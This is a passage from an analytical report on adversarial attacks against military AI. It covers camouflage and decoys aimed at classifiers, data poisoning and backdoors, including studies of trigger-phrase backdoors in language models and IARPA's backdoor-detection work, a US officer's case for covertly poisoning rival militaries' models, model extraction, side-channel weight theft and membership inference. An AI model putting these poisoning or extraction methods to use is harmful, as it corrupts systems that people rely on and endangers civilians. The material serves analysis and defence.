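Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA asked for better "de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel". In others, it asked for software to remove background clutter from sensor data, or to help missiles tell targets from clutter. For electronic warfare, it wanted tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, a library of interference algorithms, and algorithms to counter an enemy's jamming.

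These examples are more about seeing through deception and disrupting radio links than about fooling an enemy's classifier. They are consistent with the scheme in PLA Daily, but only the jamming tools would help carry it out. The researchers had no classified requests, and an army might keep its most sensitive counter-AI work out of public tenders. Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so many were probably experiments. Probasco and colleagues point out that it is unclear from the requests whether any of them led to a working system that the PLA adopted.

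Chinese companies advertise products that would suit the scheme. Huaqin Technology sells camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras. JX Gauss offers full-size inflatable copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false radar targets. The advertisements don't show that the PLA has bought these products or that they work against AI, and armies were buying camouflage nets and inflatable vehicles long before anyone used machine learning to find targets.

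The software products are more closely related to AI. RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates test cases that try to fool a model, and Tencent Cloud runs a programme that attacks large models to find their flaws. The companies market these as defences, but Singer and Graham argue that they also build skills useful for attack. That is plausible, because a program that searches for inputs that fool one's own model produces adversarial examples. To attack a foreign military model, the user would still need a copy of it or have to rely on examples made for another model fooling it too.

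### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Since 2024 Russia has sent foam and wooden decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, along with its armed Shahed and Geran drones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which focuses a radar's pulse and reflects it back towards the source, so that a small drone returns a much stronger echo. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half the drones in these attacks, but a report he links to, from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, gives a share of about 40 percent.

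Which side spends more depends mostly on what the defender fires. Suppose Russia launches 100 drones, including 40 decoys that cost $10,000 each, the upper end of Maurin's estimate. The decoys cost $400,000 in total. If the defender fires one $500,000 missile at each decoy, it spends $20 million, 50 times as much. If it instead fires one of Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drones at each decoy, it spends $100,000, a quarter of what the decoys cost, even though the deception works equally well. Russia might still benefit if the decoys kept the defender too busy to stop the armed drones.

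Ukraine has copied the method with Spectr, a long-range decoy meant to exhaust Russian air defences. It has also used decoys on the ground. The Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024), relaying US media reports, described wooden and inflatable copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. Russia considered the real launchers such a threat that it hunted them with Iskander-M ballistic missiles and long-range cruise missiles.

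None of this requires the enemy to use AI, and a defender who suspects a decoy may shoot anyway because the next drone could be armed. Maurin wants to go further and design deceptions for the whole automated chain that detects, classifies and selects targets. He makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a new false signature to work best the first time it appears, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake.

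### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023, satellite images showed tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. Some observers thought the tyres were protection against drones. Others thought they were meant to confuse missiles that compare their camera images with stored images of the target.

A year later, TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed the second explanation. The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), does not support so strong a reading. Moore was explaining why soldiers should be able to retrain models themselves, and gave what she called the "classic unclassified example". She said "a lot of computer-vision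 models" have trouble identifying a plane from above if the enemy has put tyres on its wings. In that passage she did not mention Russia's intentions, describe a test or give an error rate.

Her remark is still useful evidence, because she worked with such models and believed that tyres could confuse them. The case for Russian intent is circumstantial but fairly good. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine was starting to use a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, which reportedly had an infrared imaging seeker. It had also recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which use such seekers. In addition, Russia painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, which would make little sense as physical protection.

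Even if Russia meant the tyres to confuse missiles, those missiles may not have used AI in the sense of a trained model. A seeker can measure how closely the scene resembles a stored picture without using such a model. Tyres could reduce the resemblance by breaking up the aircraft's outline or changing its heat pattern. There is no public evidence that the tyres made a Ukrainian missile miss a bomber.

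### Striped trucks

The zebra-striped trucks that appeared in late May 2026 are the clearest recent example of camouflage aimed at AI-guided drones. Ukraine had expanded its attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, a US-made drone that reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, AI may flag an object for the Hornet's operator, who selects it and leaves the drone to complete the attack. One person might therefore supervise several drones at once and overlook a truck that the software did not flag.

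The evidence of intent is better for the zebra stripes than for the tyres, although it comes from bloggers and not from the Russian command. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that the Russian channel Military Informant gave the same purpose but doubted that the stripes would affect current algorithms, and said that only practice would show whether they did.

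Experts outside Russia were more willing to believe the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that the patterns would "certainly" affect a detector that had not been trained on them. The detector's makers cannot simply loosen it to match any kind of truck, because it might then match civilian vehicles too. For example, De Cubber said, a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses.

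Newdick notes that the paint may do little against infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths. He also suggests that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. A painted truck would then be easier to find than a plain green one. Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that Russia could then change the pattern, so the drones would need retraining again. The leaf-like swirls that followed the first stripes may be an early example of such a change.

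Who wins such a race depends on how fast each side can adapt. At the CSIS event, Moore complained that if a model takes six months to learn about tyres, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. The host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague who studies AI in Ukraine and believes that models there need to change every week because Russian tactics change that often. Repainting a truck may take an afternoon, but an army has to repaint hundreds of them, while its enemy can send a retrained model to every drone as a software update. If Ukraine already has the images it needs for retraining, the advantage from repainting may not last as long as it first appears.

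Ukrainian officials deny that the stripes help. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", said Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he has an obvious reason to discourage the practice. He could also be right about the strikes even if the paint fools the software, because people still fly the drones. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reports that remote human operators control battlefield drones and that the stripes do not fool them. The loss of a striped truck therefore reveals little about whether the paint fooled the software. A truck's survival reveals little either, because it may have driven down a road that no drone was watching.

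Ukraine could probably measure the effect of the stripes from its own drones' recordings. If the software flagged 60 percent of plain trucks and 40 percent of striped ones, analysts would need about 95 trucks of each kind for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would have to compare trucks filmed from similar heights and in similar light, and count the trucks the software flagged, not those the operator hit. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL only that both sides were continuously adapting, and declined to discuss specifics. It has good reason to withhold them, because Russia could use a published detection rate to decide whether to keep painting its trucks.

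### US Army plans and exercises

The US Army is preparing to use deception against enemies who find and strike targets quickly. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Captain Paul Dolan, 2025) describes how signals intelligence and drones in Ukraine have sped up targeting so much that detection often leads to immediate attack, and proposes deception as part of the answer. Speed helps the deceiver, because an enemy who fires at once has little time to check whether the target is real. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, October 2026) reported that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. A concept of operations describes how an army intends to fight, so this is evidence only of what the Army plans to do.

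An Army brigade has tried a ruse very similar to the one at Zhurihe. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* reports that the 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division set up inflatable guns and transmitters that sent false signals during an exercise. Its opponents attacked the decoys and revealed their own positions. As at Zhurihe, the result shows that decoys can draw fire from a force with modern sensors, but not that they fooled a classifier.

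The transmitters probably mattered, since an inflatable gun alone gives a radio intercept team nothing to find. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in August 2024 that "you can't just put [up] an inflatable F-35" and expect everyone to believe it. He thought that advanced algorithms would detect a crude decoy immediately, so a convincing one would have to imitate an aircraft's signature and the normal pattern of activity around it. That makes decoys more expensive. A fake F-35 with fake fuel trucks, ground crews and radio traffic may still cost far less than the real aircraft, but a unit would need more than a few minutes to set it up.

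Some Americans want the military to attack the enemy's AI more broadly. *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article in C4ISRNET, calls for a doctrine of AI countermeasures. It proposes polluting China's large language models, exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders, and damaging AI hardware with radio-frequency weapons. It also recommends using Conway's Law, which says that a system's design tends to mirror the organisation that built it, to predict where Chinese software will have flaws. The article is no better evidence of US policy than a single PLA Daily article is of China's.

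### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's known research programmes in this field focus on defence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop both models that resist adversarial examples and tools for testing those models. RAND's outdoor patch test showed, however, that attacks that succeed in the laboratory may not threaten a fielded system.

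DARPA's later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), addresses that gap. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack the military's own AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. Unlike outside observers of the war in Ukraine, such a team can see both the decoy and the software's output, so it could measure directly how often a deception fools a classifier and how often a human operator then corrects the mistake. The same measurements would help anyone planning to attack similar systems abroad, so the Pentagon has a strong reason to keep the most informative results secret.

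## What could poisoning an adversary's data achieve?

Data poisoning corrupts the data used to train an adversary's next model, so an attacker can begin years before a war. Camouflage and decoys target a model that has already been trained, and often stop working when the enemy retrains it.

### Wrong labels, backdoors and false precedents

The simplest poison is a wrong label. Suppose a training set contains n correctly labelled images of a certain missile launcher, and an opponent adds m similar images labelled "truck". The model's average error on these images is lowest when it gives such a vehicle a probability of being a launcher of

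p = n / (n + m)

With 50 correct images and 75 false ones, p is 40 percent, and a system that reports launchers only above 50 percent will miss this one. To hide a familiar launcher with 10,000 correct images, the opponent would need at least 10,000 false ones. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models also learn from similar vehicles. But it explains why rare or new equipment is the easiest to hide. The owner can discover the poisoning by testing the model on correctly labelled images of the launcher that were kept out of training.

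A backdoor usually passes that test. Few or no training images contain the trigger apart from the attacker's own, so n is close to zero for images with it. A few false examples can then determine what the model learns about the trigger. The owner's test images don't contain the trigger either, so the model's accuracy looks normal.

Checking the labels does not catch every poisoning attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which no single training image looks suspicious. Other backdoors use an ordinary object, such as a red car, as the trigger, so the attacker has to change some labels but none of the images. An attacker with access to the model's weights may plant the backdoor there instead of in the data.

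False precedents teach a model the wrong lesson from events that really happened. Suppose that software for predicting attacks has records of 20 nights when supply trucks left a certain depot, and that an attack followed on 10 of them. It should estimate a 50 percent risk of attack after such a night. If the opponent then sends the trucks out on 80 more nights without attacking, the records show 10 attacks in 100 nights, and the estimate falls to 10 percent. Every record is accurate, so checking the data for errors will not reveal the deception. People can be misled in the same way, as when Egypt's repeated exercises near the Suez Canal helped persuade Israel that the preparations of October 1973 were only another exercise.

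### Corrupting live data

A decision support system like Maven also uses data that its models were not trained on, such as maps, target lists and new intelligence reports. An attacker who corrupts this data gives the models false information without changing them.

An accident in the war with Iran showed how much harm one wrong record can do. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a girls' school and killed at least 165 people, mostly children. The New York Times reported that military investigators traced the mistake to outdated data. The Iranian military had once used the building, and nobody had updated the US records after it became a school about ten years earlier. A false record planted by an enemy could pass through the same process. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in decision support software can lead to misidentified targets, more civilian harm or unintended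 escalation, even when a person is formally in control.

False live data takes effect immediately, but it affects only decisions that draw on it, and it stops working when someone corrects the record. Poisoned training data does nothing until the owner trains a model on it, and deleting the bad images afterward doesn't help unless the owner also retrains. Mistakes caused by poisoned training data are also harder to trace. An analyst who doubts a target can look up the record behind it, but can't look up which training images produced a particular weight.

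The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) uses "data poisoning" for both kinds of corruption, and for tampering with ready-made models that others build on. It points out that in all these cases users may never see the original manipulation, only its later effects on a search result or a recommendation.

### Conti's case for covert poisoning

US officers have discussed attacking adversaries' AI for several years. In a Marine Corps thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Strom (2021) urged the United States to invest in attacks on machine learning and used simulated data to compare poisoning with adversarial examples. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, went further in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), proposing that the United States secretly poison the military AI of countries such as China and Russia.

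These countries increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and their models learn from data that they collect in peacetime. Conti argues that the United States could therefore weaken the models before a war, without an open confrontation, and for much less than the victims would spend on finding and repairing the damage. Corrupted data, he writes, "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification", especially in combination with camouflage and decoys, though he doesn't claim that it would make American equipment undetectable. Even a modest increase in misidentification could be valuable. If an enemy's drones found 80 percent of US launchers instead of 90 percent, twice as many launchers would escape detection.

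Conti also expects poisoning to help the attacker however the enemy responds. Its commanders will make more mistakes if they keep using the corrupted system, and will have to return to slower human methods if they stop trusting it.

Conti thinks a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme would have the best chance of poisoning its data, but would also be the hardest and riskiest option to use. Such a person could see the data, labels and tests, which an outside hacker might have to guess. In support, Conti cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that more than 90 percent of Chinese students who come to the United States for an AI doctorate stay there. This figure offers limited support, because those who stay don't work in Chinese military laboratories. Conti's plan would depend on the few who go back, or on recruiting people who never left China.

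Conti acknowledges that China and Russia are developing ways to verify their data and detect anomalies. They could also poison American systems, which he considers particularly vulnerable because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A poisoned US model might mistake friendly troops for enemies, or give critical supplies too low a priority. And if a corrupted enemy system killed civilians, the enemy might blame the United States, especially if it had found evidence of tampering. Conti would therefore design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He accepts that poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world, but thinks protecting American troops justifies it.

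Some of the benefits he describes are hard to obtain together. A covert operation remains deniable only while the enemy doesn't know about it, but commanders must notice that something is wrong before they lose trust in their software. Once they notice, they can retrain on an older copy of the data. The attacker may also never learn whether the poison worked, since that would require access to the finished model, so a government would be taking a large gamble if it sent tanks into battle relying on an untested backdoor.

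The danger to civilians depends partly on which mistake the model learns to make. A model that learns to mistake launchers for trucks will miss targets, while one that learns to mistake certain trucks for launchers will cause its users to waste missiles. That waste may suit the attacker, but the strikes will also endanger anyone who drives such a truck. Conti's narrow triggers would reduce this danger if they worked as intended.

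In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen consider whether international law would allow an attack that corrupts the data behind China's AI research, but they do not advocate one. They recall a precedent for such covert sabotage from the early 1980s, when the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that, by their account, eventually caused a pipeline disaster.

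### How many poisoned examples are enough?

A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). This makes poisoning much more practical than if the attacker had to corrupt a fixed percentage of the data, because the largest data sets are enormous. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

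After training on 250 such documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish when their input contained the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1 percent of the training data, which for the largest models would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

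This fits the reasoning about n and m. More clean text adds almost no examples that contain the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. The same should be true of images, so the number of poisoned examples probably matters more than their percentage in a military image set too. The figure of 250 doesn't carry over, because the number needed will depend on the model, the trigger and the error the attacker wants. Gibberish is also a crude effect, and is easier to recognise than a failure to detect a launcher.

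The ease of the attack carries over least to military data. Anyone can put 250 documents on the public web, and nobody reads most web text before a company trains a model on it. In a closed set of 50,000 military images, 250 poisoned ones would make up 0.5 percent, and an analyst would normally have looked at each one to label it.

Backdoors can also weaken with further training. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor slowly became less reliable. An army that updates a model every week with new, clean images may weaken an old backdoor in the same way. If the army instead retrains from scratch on its whole archive, the new model will learn from the poisoned images again.

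### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean data can sometimes make poison more effective. In one experiment, they used a small image classifier that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to one corner of each and labelled them all "7". They then tested whether the patch would also make the classifier read 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although no training images of those digits had carried the patch.

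| Training data | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 |
|---|---|
| Poisoned digits, without extra clean ones | 9.8% |
| With 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 added | 60.5% |
| With 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 added instead | 6.2% |

Clean images of the digits 0 to 4 helped the backdoor spread to digits that the researchers had never poisoned. In the poisoned images, the patch and the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 always appeared together with the label "7", so the model could link the label to either. When the model was also trained on the same shapes without the patch and with their correct labels, only the patch could explain the label "7" on the poisoned images. Clean data was necessary only for this spread, because the patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 with or without clean data.

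They found a larger effect in language models. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. After they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for the share L of the behaviour that the trained model picks up:

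L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned data, to 1, for clean data that matches it except for the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76 percent with 100,000 matching clean lists added. These figures are close to the measured 0 and 72 percent, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the agreement is weak evidence for the formula.

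The language result may have little bearing on targeting, because this kind of hidden transfer requires both models to start from the same weights. The digit result is more relevant, because clean data strengthened the backdoor, and a military image set contains many clean photographs of the same vehicles whose images an attacker might poison. A mark planted only on images of trucks might then also hide launchers. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could find little wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data. But handwritten digits are far simpler than drone footage, and nobody has published the same experiment with military vehicles.

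### Finding and removing a backdoor

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years studying how to defend against such attacks. In its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, research teams received finished models and had to identify which contained backdoors. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has other models of the same kind for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the inputs that makes the model give a certain answer to many of them. If the search finds an unusually effective change, it may have recovered the trigger. This method was probably the most successful in the programme, but it needs much more computing power.

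Neither method is fully reliable. Techniques that worked on images often failed on language and needed substantial redesign. No team could be certain that a model was clean after removing a backdoor. Models also develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model whose training images always show cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A defender who finds such a flaw can't easily tell whether it came from an enemy or from careless training. Natural trojans may also make poisoning unnecessary, because an attacker with a copy of the model could search for a weakness that is already there.

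A backdoor's reliability also depends on the kind of trigger. Organisers of a 2024 competition planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier. Small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face or a green star, caused the intended error 92 to 98 percent of the time. Ordinary objects, such as a fork or a chair, did so only 18 to 43 percent of the time. An army would have to put its trigger on a real vehicle. A painted emblem resembles the pasted pictures, but a high-flying drone might not resolve it, as happened with RAND's patches. Everyday objects would look less suspicious but might fail more often than they worked. Reese and colleagues point out that an unreliable backdoor can still be useful if the model meets the trigger many times. It might hide 30 trucks in a convoy of 100 but would be a poor way to protect a single launcher.

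Military developers have some advantages over the TrojAI teams. They usually have the training data and can train a clean model for comparison, and many of their object detectors are small enough for weight analysis. The programme tested object detectors, so its image results are a better guide to targeting software than its text results. Large language models are harder to defend. Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods obsolete for them because there are too many possible inputs to search.

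### Reaching a closed data set

To poison an adversary's model, an attacker must first get the poisoned data into its training data. Military networks are harder to enter than the web, but intruders sometimes succeed. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud-computing platform. An intruder who can read files can't necessarily change thousands of training images without anyone noticing, so the breach is better evidence for the danger of theft than of poisoning.

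An opponent can stage activity for enemy drones to film without having access to the training files, but the enemy's analysts still choose the labels, and they will usually label a truck as a truck. If a decoy launcher is good enough to fool the analysts, they will label it "launcher", and the model will learn to report similar decoys as launchers.

An adversary could also reach military systems by poisoning the data used to train commercial AI. In May 2026, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks. Language models learn largely from the public web, where Souly and colleagues' results apply most directly. A backdoor in such a model's weights could enter a classified network without anyone breaking in. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argued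 that armed forces might need to insulate their systems from commercial models because of risks like this.

Companies train their models further before selling them, but this may not remove the poison. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the original training data, and three out of four kinds of attack survived further training. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered this problem in its own systems, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026). A poisoned language model would be more likely to distort a summary or a recommendation than to keep a truck from being detected in camera images, because separate detection models search the images.

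### Civilian data as a target

Much of the data that armed forces use comes from civilian sources. Maven combines information from the military's own sensors with material from data brokers and social media, according to the Brennan Center. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that AI analysis of such large collections makes data corruption possible as a military strategy. An army that once hid its headquarters from spies might now try to falsify the records that software would use to locate the headquarters. PLA Daily's scheme for attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power follows similar reasoning.

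Bresnick and Probasco also warn that data poisoning could have profound consequences for civilian uses of data. If an army buys phone-location records to find enemy barracks, its opponent has a reason to add false records to the market, where city planners and aid agencies may also buy them. The false records could also make an apartment building look like a barracks, which would be far more dangerous for its residents than for either army.

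The legal scholar Samuel White argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoning military data can also harm civilians. Civilian and military organisations share and reuse the same data sets, so corruption can spread to medical systems or humanitarian supplies. Poisoning an armoured vehicle's fuel, he writes, damages that vehicle and harms few civilians. The spread he describes is plausible, but he cites no case in which military poisoning has caused it. The risk is greatest for shared sources such as maps, satellite images and location records, and much smaller for a classified collection of tank photographs.

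Armies have already begun physical attacks on civilian data. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien (2026) discusses Ukrainian attacks on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, and expects data centres to become accepted strategic targets. The owner of a data centre knows at once when a drone shuts it down, but an aid agency might not notice for months that its population database had been corrupted, and it couldn't safely restore an old copy until it had worked out when the corruption began.

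## What can a stolen model reveal about its owner's data and weaknesses?

A military model's weights depend on the images its owner collected, and its errors often show where the owner had few images. An intelligence service can therefore learn about the owner as well as the software by querying the model from outside, stealing its weights, or recovering it from captured equipment.

| Route | What the attacker gets | Main difficulty |
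|---|---|---|
| Querying | A substitute that gives similar answers | Reaching the model often enough |
| Stealing the weights | An exact copy | Breaking into the owner's computers |
| Capturing equipment | Perhaps an exact copy, with the software and stored images around it | Crash damage and encryption |

### Copying a model from its answers

Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* that model extraction gives the attacker a substitute on which to run white-box attacks before trying the results on the original. The substitute is usually approximate. A yes-or-no answer from the original carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 answers carry at most 10,000 bits, while a medium-sized image classifier with 11 million 16-bit weights holds 176 million bits. The rest of the information has to come from the attacker's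 own training images.

Researchers have recovered exact weights from queries, but only for certain networks. Many models are built from units whose output is zero until the input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. For example, a unit that computes 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) outputs zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. An attacker who finds the bend and measures the slope can write 6 × max(0, x − 2), which behaves identically. Repeating this for every unit reconstructs the network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on fairly small or simple networks. They do not work on the larger image networks with 16-bit arithmetic that the team studied.

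Commercial models, which anyone can access, are easier to query than military ones. But if a captured drone still works, its captors can show it as many pictures as they like.

### Stealing the weights

A thief with the weights can compute gradients directly, without guessing at the model's design. But *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* argues that an attacker who already has access to a network will often find ordinary hacking more practical than gradient-based attacks.

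But the stolen file may differ from the model in the field. Developers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, for instance by rounding 32-bit weights to 8-bit whole numbers. Rounding can slightly change the model's accuracy, and an adversarial example designed for the original may no longer work. The thief should therefore repeat the conversion before testing anything, which requires knowing how the developers did it.

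### The drone computers in Zaporizhzhia

Ukraine has already recovered useful information from a captured AI system. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had sent it towards the station and left it to choose the exact target. The drones used in attacks like this one had no antennas, and each carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the US company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars.

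Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted. Investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and code that showed which objects it was meant to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. They learned this by reading files, so it is more certain than anything they could have inferred from the model's behaviour.

The officials did not mention the weights. But a drone without an antenna has to carry its whole model, so investigators with an intact, unencrypted computer could probably copy the model too. They could then test camouflage against the copy.

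Other weapons may offer similar opportunities. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence suggested the V2U attack drone compares its camera's view with images stored on a 128-gigabyte drive. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports that the agency found a Jetson Orin computer in an S-71 Monochrome cruise missile in August 2026, but concluded only that the missile might use AI.

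Ukraine may be able to get part of some Russian models without capturing anything. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian developers build on Western and Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Ukraine can study these base models, though not the changes the Russians made to them. The models CSIS names are best known as language models, so this probably helps more against software that summarises reports than against a drone's object detector.

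### Reading weights from an encrypted computer

Encryption would stop investigators from simply copying the files, but the computer still has to use the weights when it runs the model, and its power consumption and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 common types of image network on a Jetson Nano and used its electromagnetic emissions to tell them apart easily. *BarraCUDA* (2023) went further and extracted weights from a Jetson Nano and a Jetson Orin Nano.

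The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from code-breaking. A network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running sum:

new sum = old sum + weight × input

The attacker feeds in known images and records the power the chip uses each time. For each weight in turn, the attacker calculates how many bits in the chip's memory would change for every possible value, then checks which value best matches the recordings.

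Qaiss and colleagues found that this works much less well on neural networks than on ciphers, partly because of rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, consecutive numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the input is 1, a weight of 0.001 or 0.003 leaves the sum at 8, so the attacker cannot tell from the sum which weight was used. Deeper layers are also harder to read, because the data passing through them varies less from one image to the next.

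In a simulation, an attacker with noise-free measurements needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key for AES, a standard cipher, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple network. A copy with about the same accuracy as the original was much easier to get. It took 5,000 recordings for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one, although 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer one.

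With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings. If a captured computer can process 100 images a second, collecting that many would take about 28 hours of continuous measurement, which a state laboratory could easily manage. The later layers are the main obstacle, because the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with depth.

*BarraCUDA* showed that real Jetson computers leak weights. But Qaiss and colleagues point out that earlier attacks recovered only small numbers of weights, mostly from the first layers of small networks, and that nobody has yet recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device. An army may not need every layer, since it can use an approximate copy to design adversarial examples.

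### Which images did the owner train on?

Many researchers consider the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, the best method of membership inference for an attacker with plenty of computing power. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, some on data that includes the image and some on data that doesn't, and records each model's confidence on that image. The scores from each group form a bell curve. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the target model's confidence.

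Even a very good test can produce weak evidence. Suppose a state has 10,000 commercial satellite images of its bases and believes that an enemy trained a model on 100 of them. The test flags 10 percent of the images that were in the training set (members) and only 0.1 percent of the others. It will flag 10 members and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged image has about a 50 percent chance of being a member. In general, this chance is

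P = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of images that are members, t is the share of members that the test flags, and f is the share of non-members that it flags. The test has done a lot, since it raised the probability from 1 to 50 percent. But if only 10 of the 10,000 images were members, the result would be about 9 percent. An image that the test doesn't flag still has a 0.9 percent chance of being a member, so a negative result is almost worthless.

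Academic evaluations often assume that half the images are members, in which case 99 percent of the images flagged by the same test would be members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the evaluation with members making up 10 percent or less of the images. They also made the attacker set the threshold for flagging an image using only its own models, because a real attacker would not know which images the target had trained on. The actual false-positive rate then differed from the intended one. In the satellite example, a rise in that rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent would cut the chance that a flagged image is a member from 50 to 17 percent.

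The attacker had 256 models for comparison, yet the share of flagged images that were in the training data often fell from nearly 100 percent to much lower levels. The set of flagged images also changed a lot when the training was repeated with different random choices. Rankings of images by how likely they were to be in the training data were more stable, so an analyst should treat the output as a list of leads.

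Groups of images can give stronger evidence than single ones. If the test flags 50 out of 1,000 images of one base, when only about one false positive is expected, the enemy probably trained on hundreds of them. The state could conclude this without knowing which ones, but it would need a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate for that kind of image.

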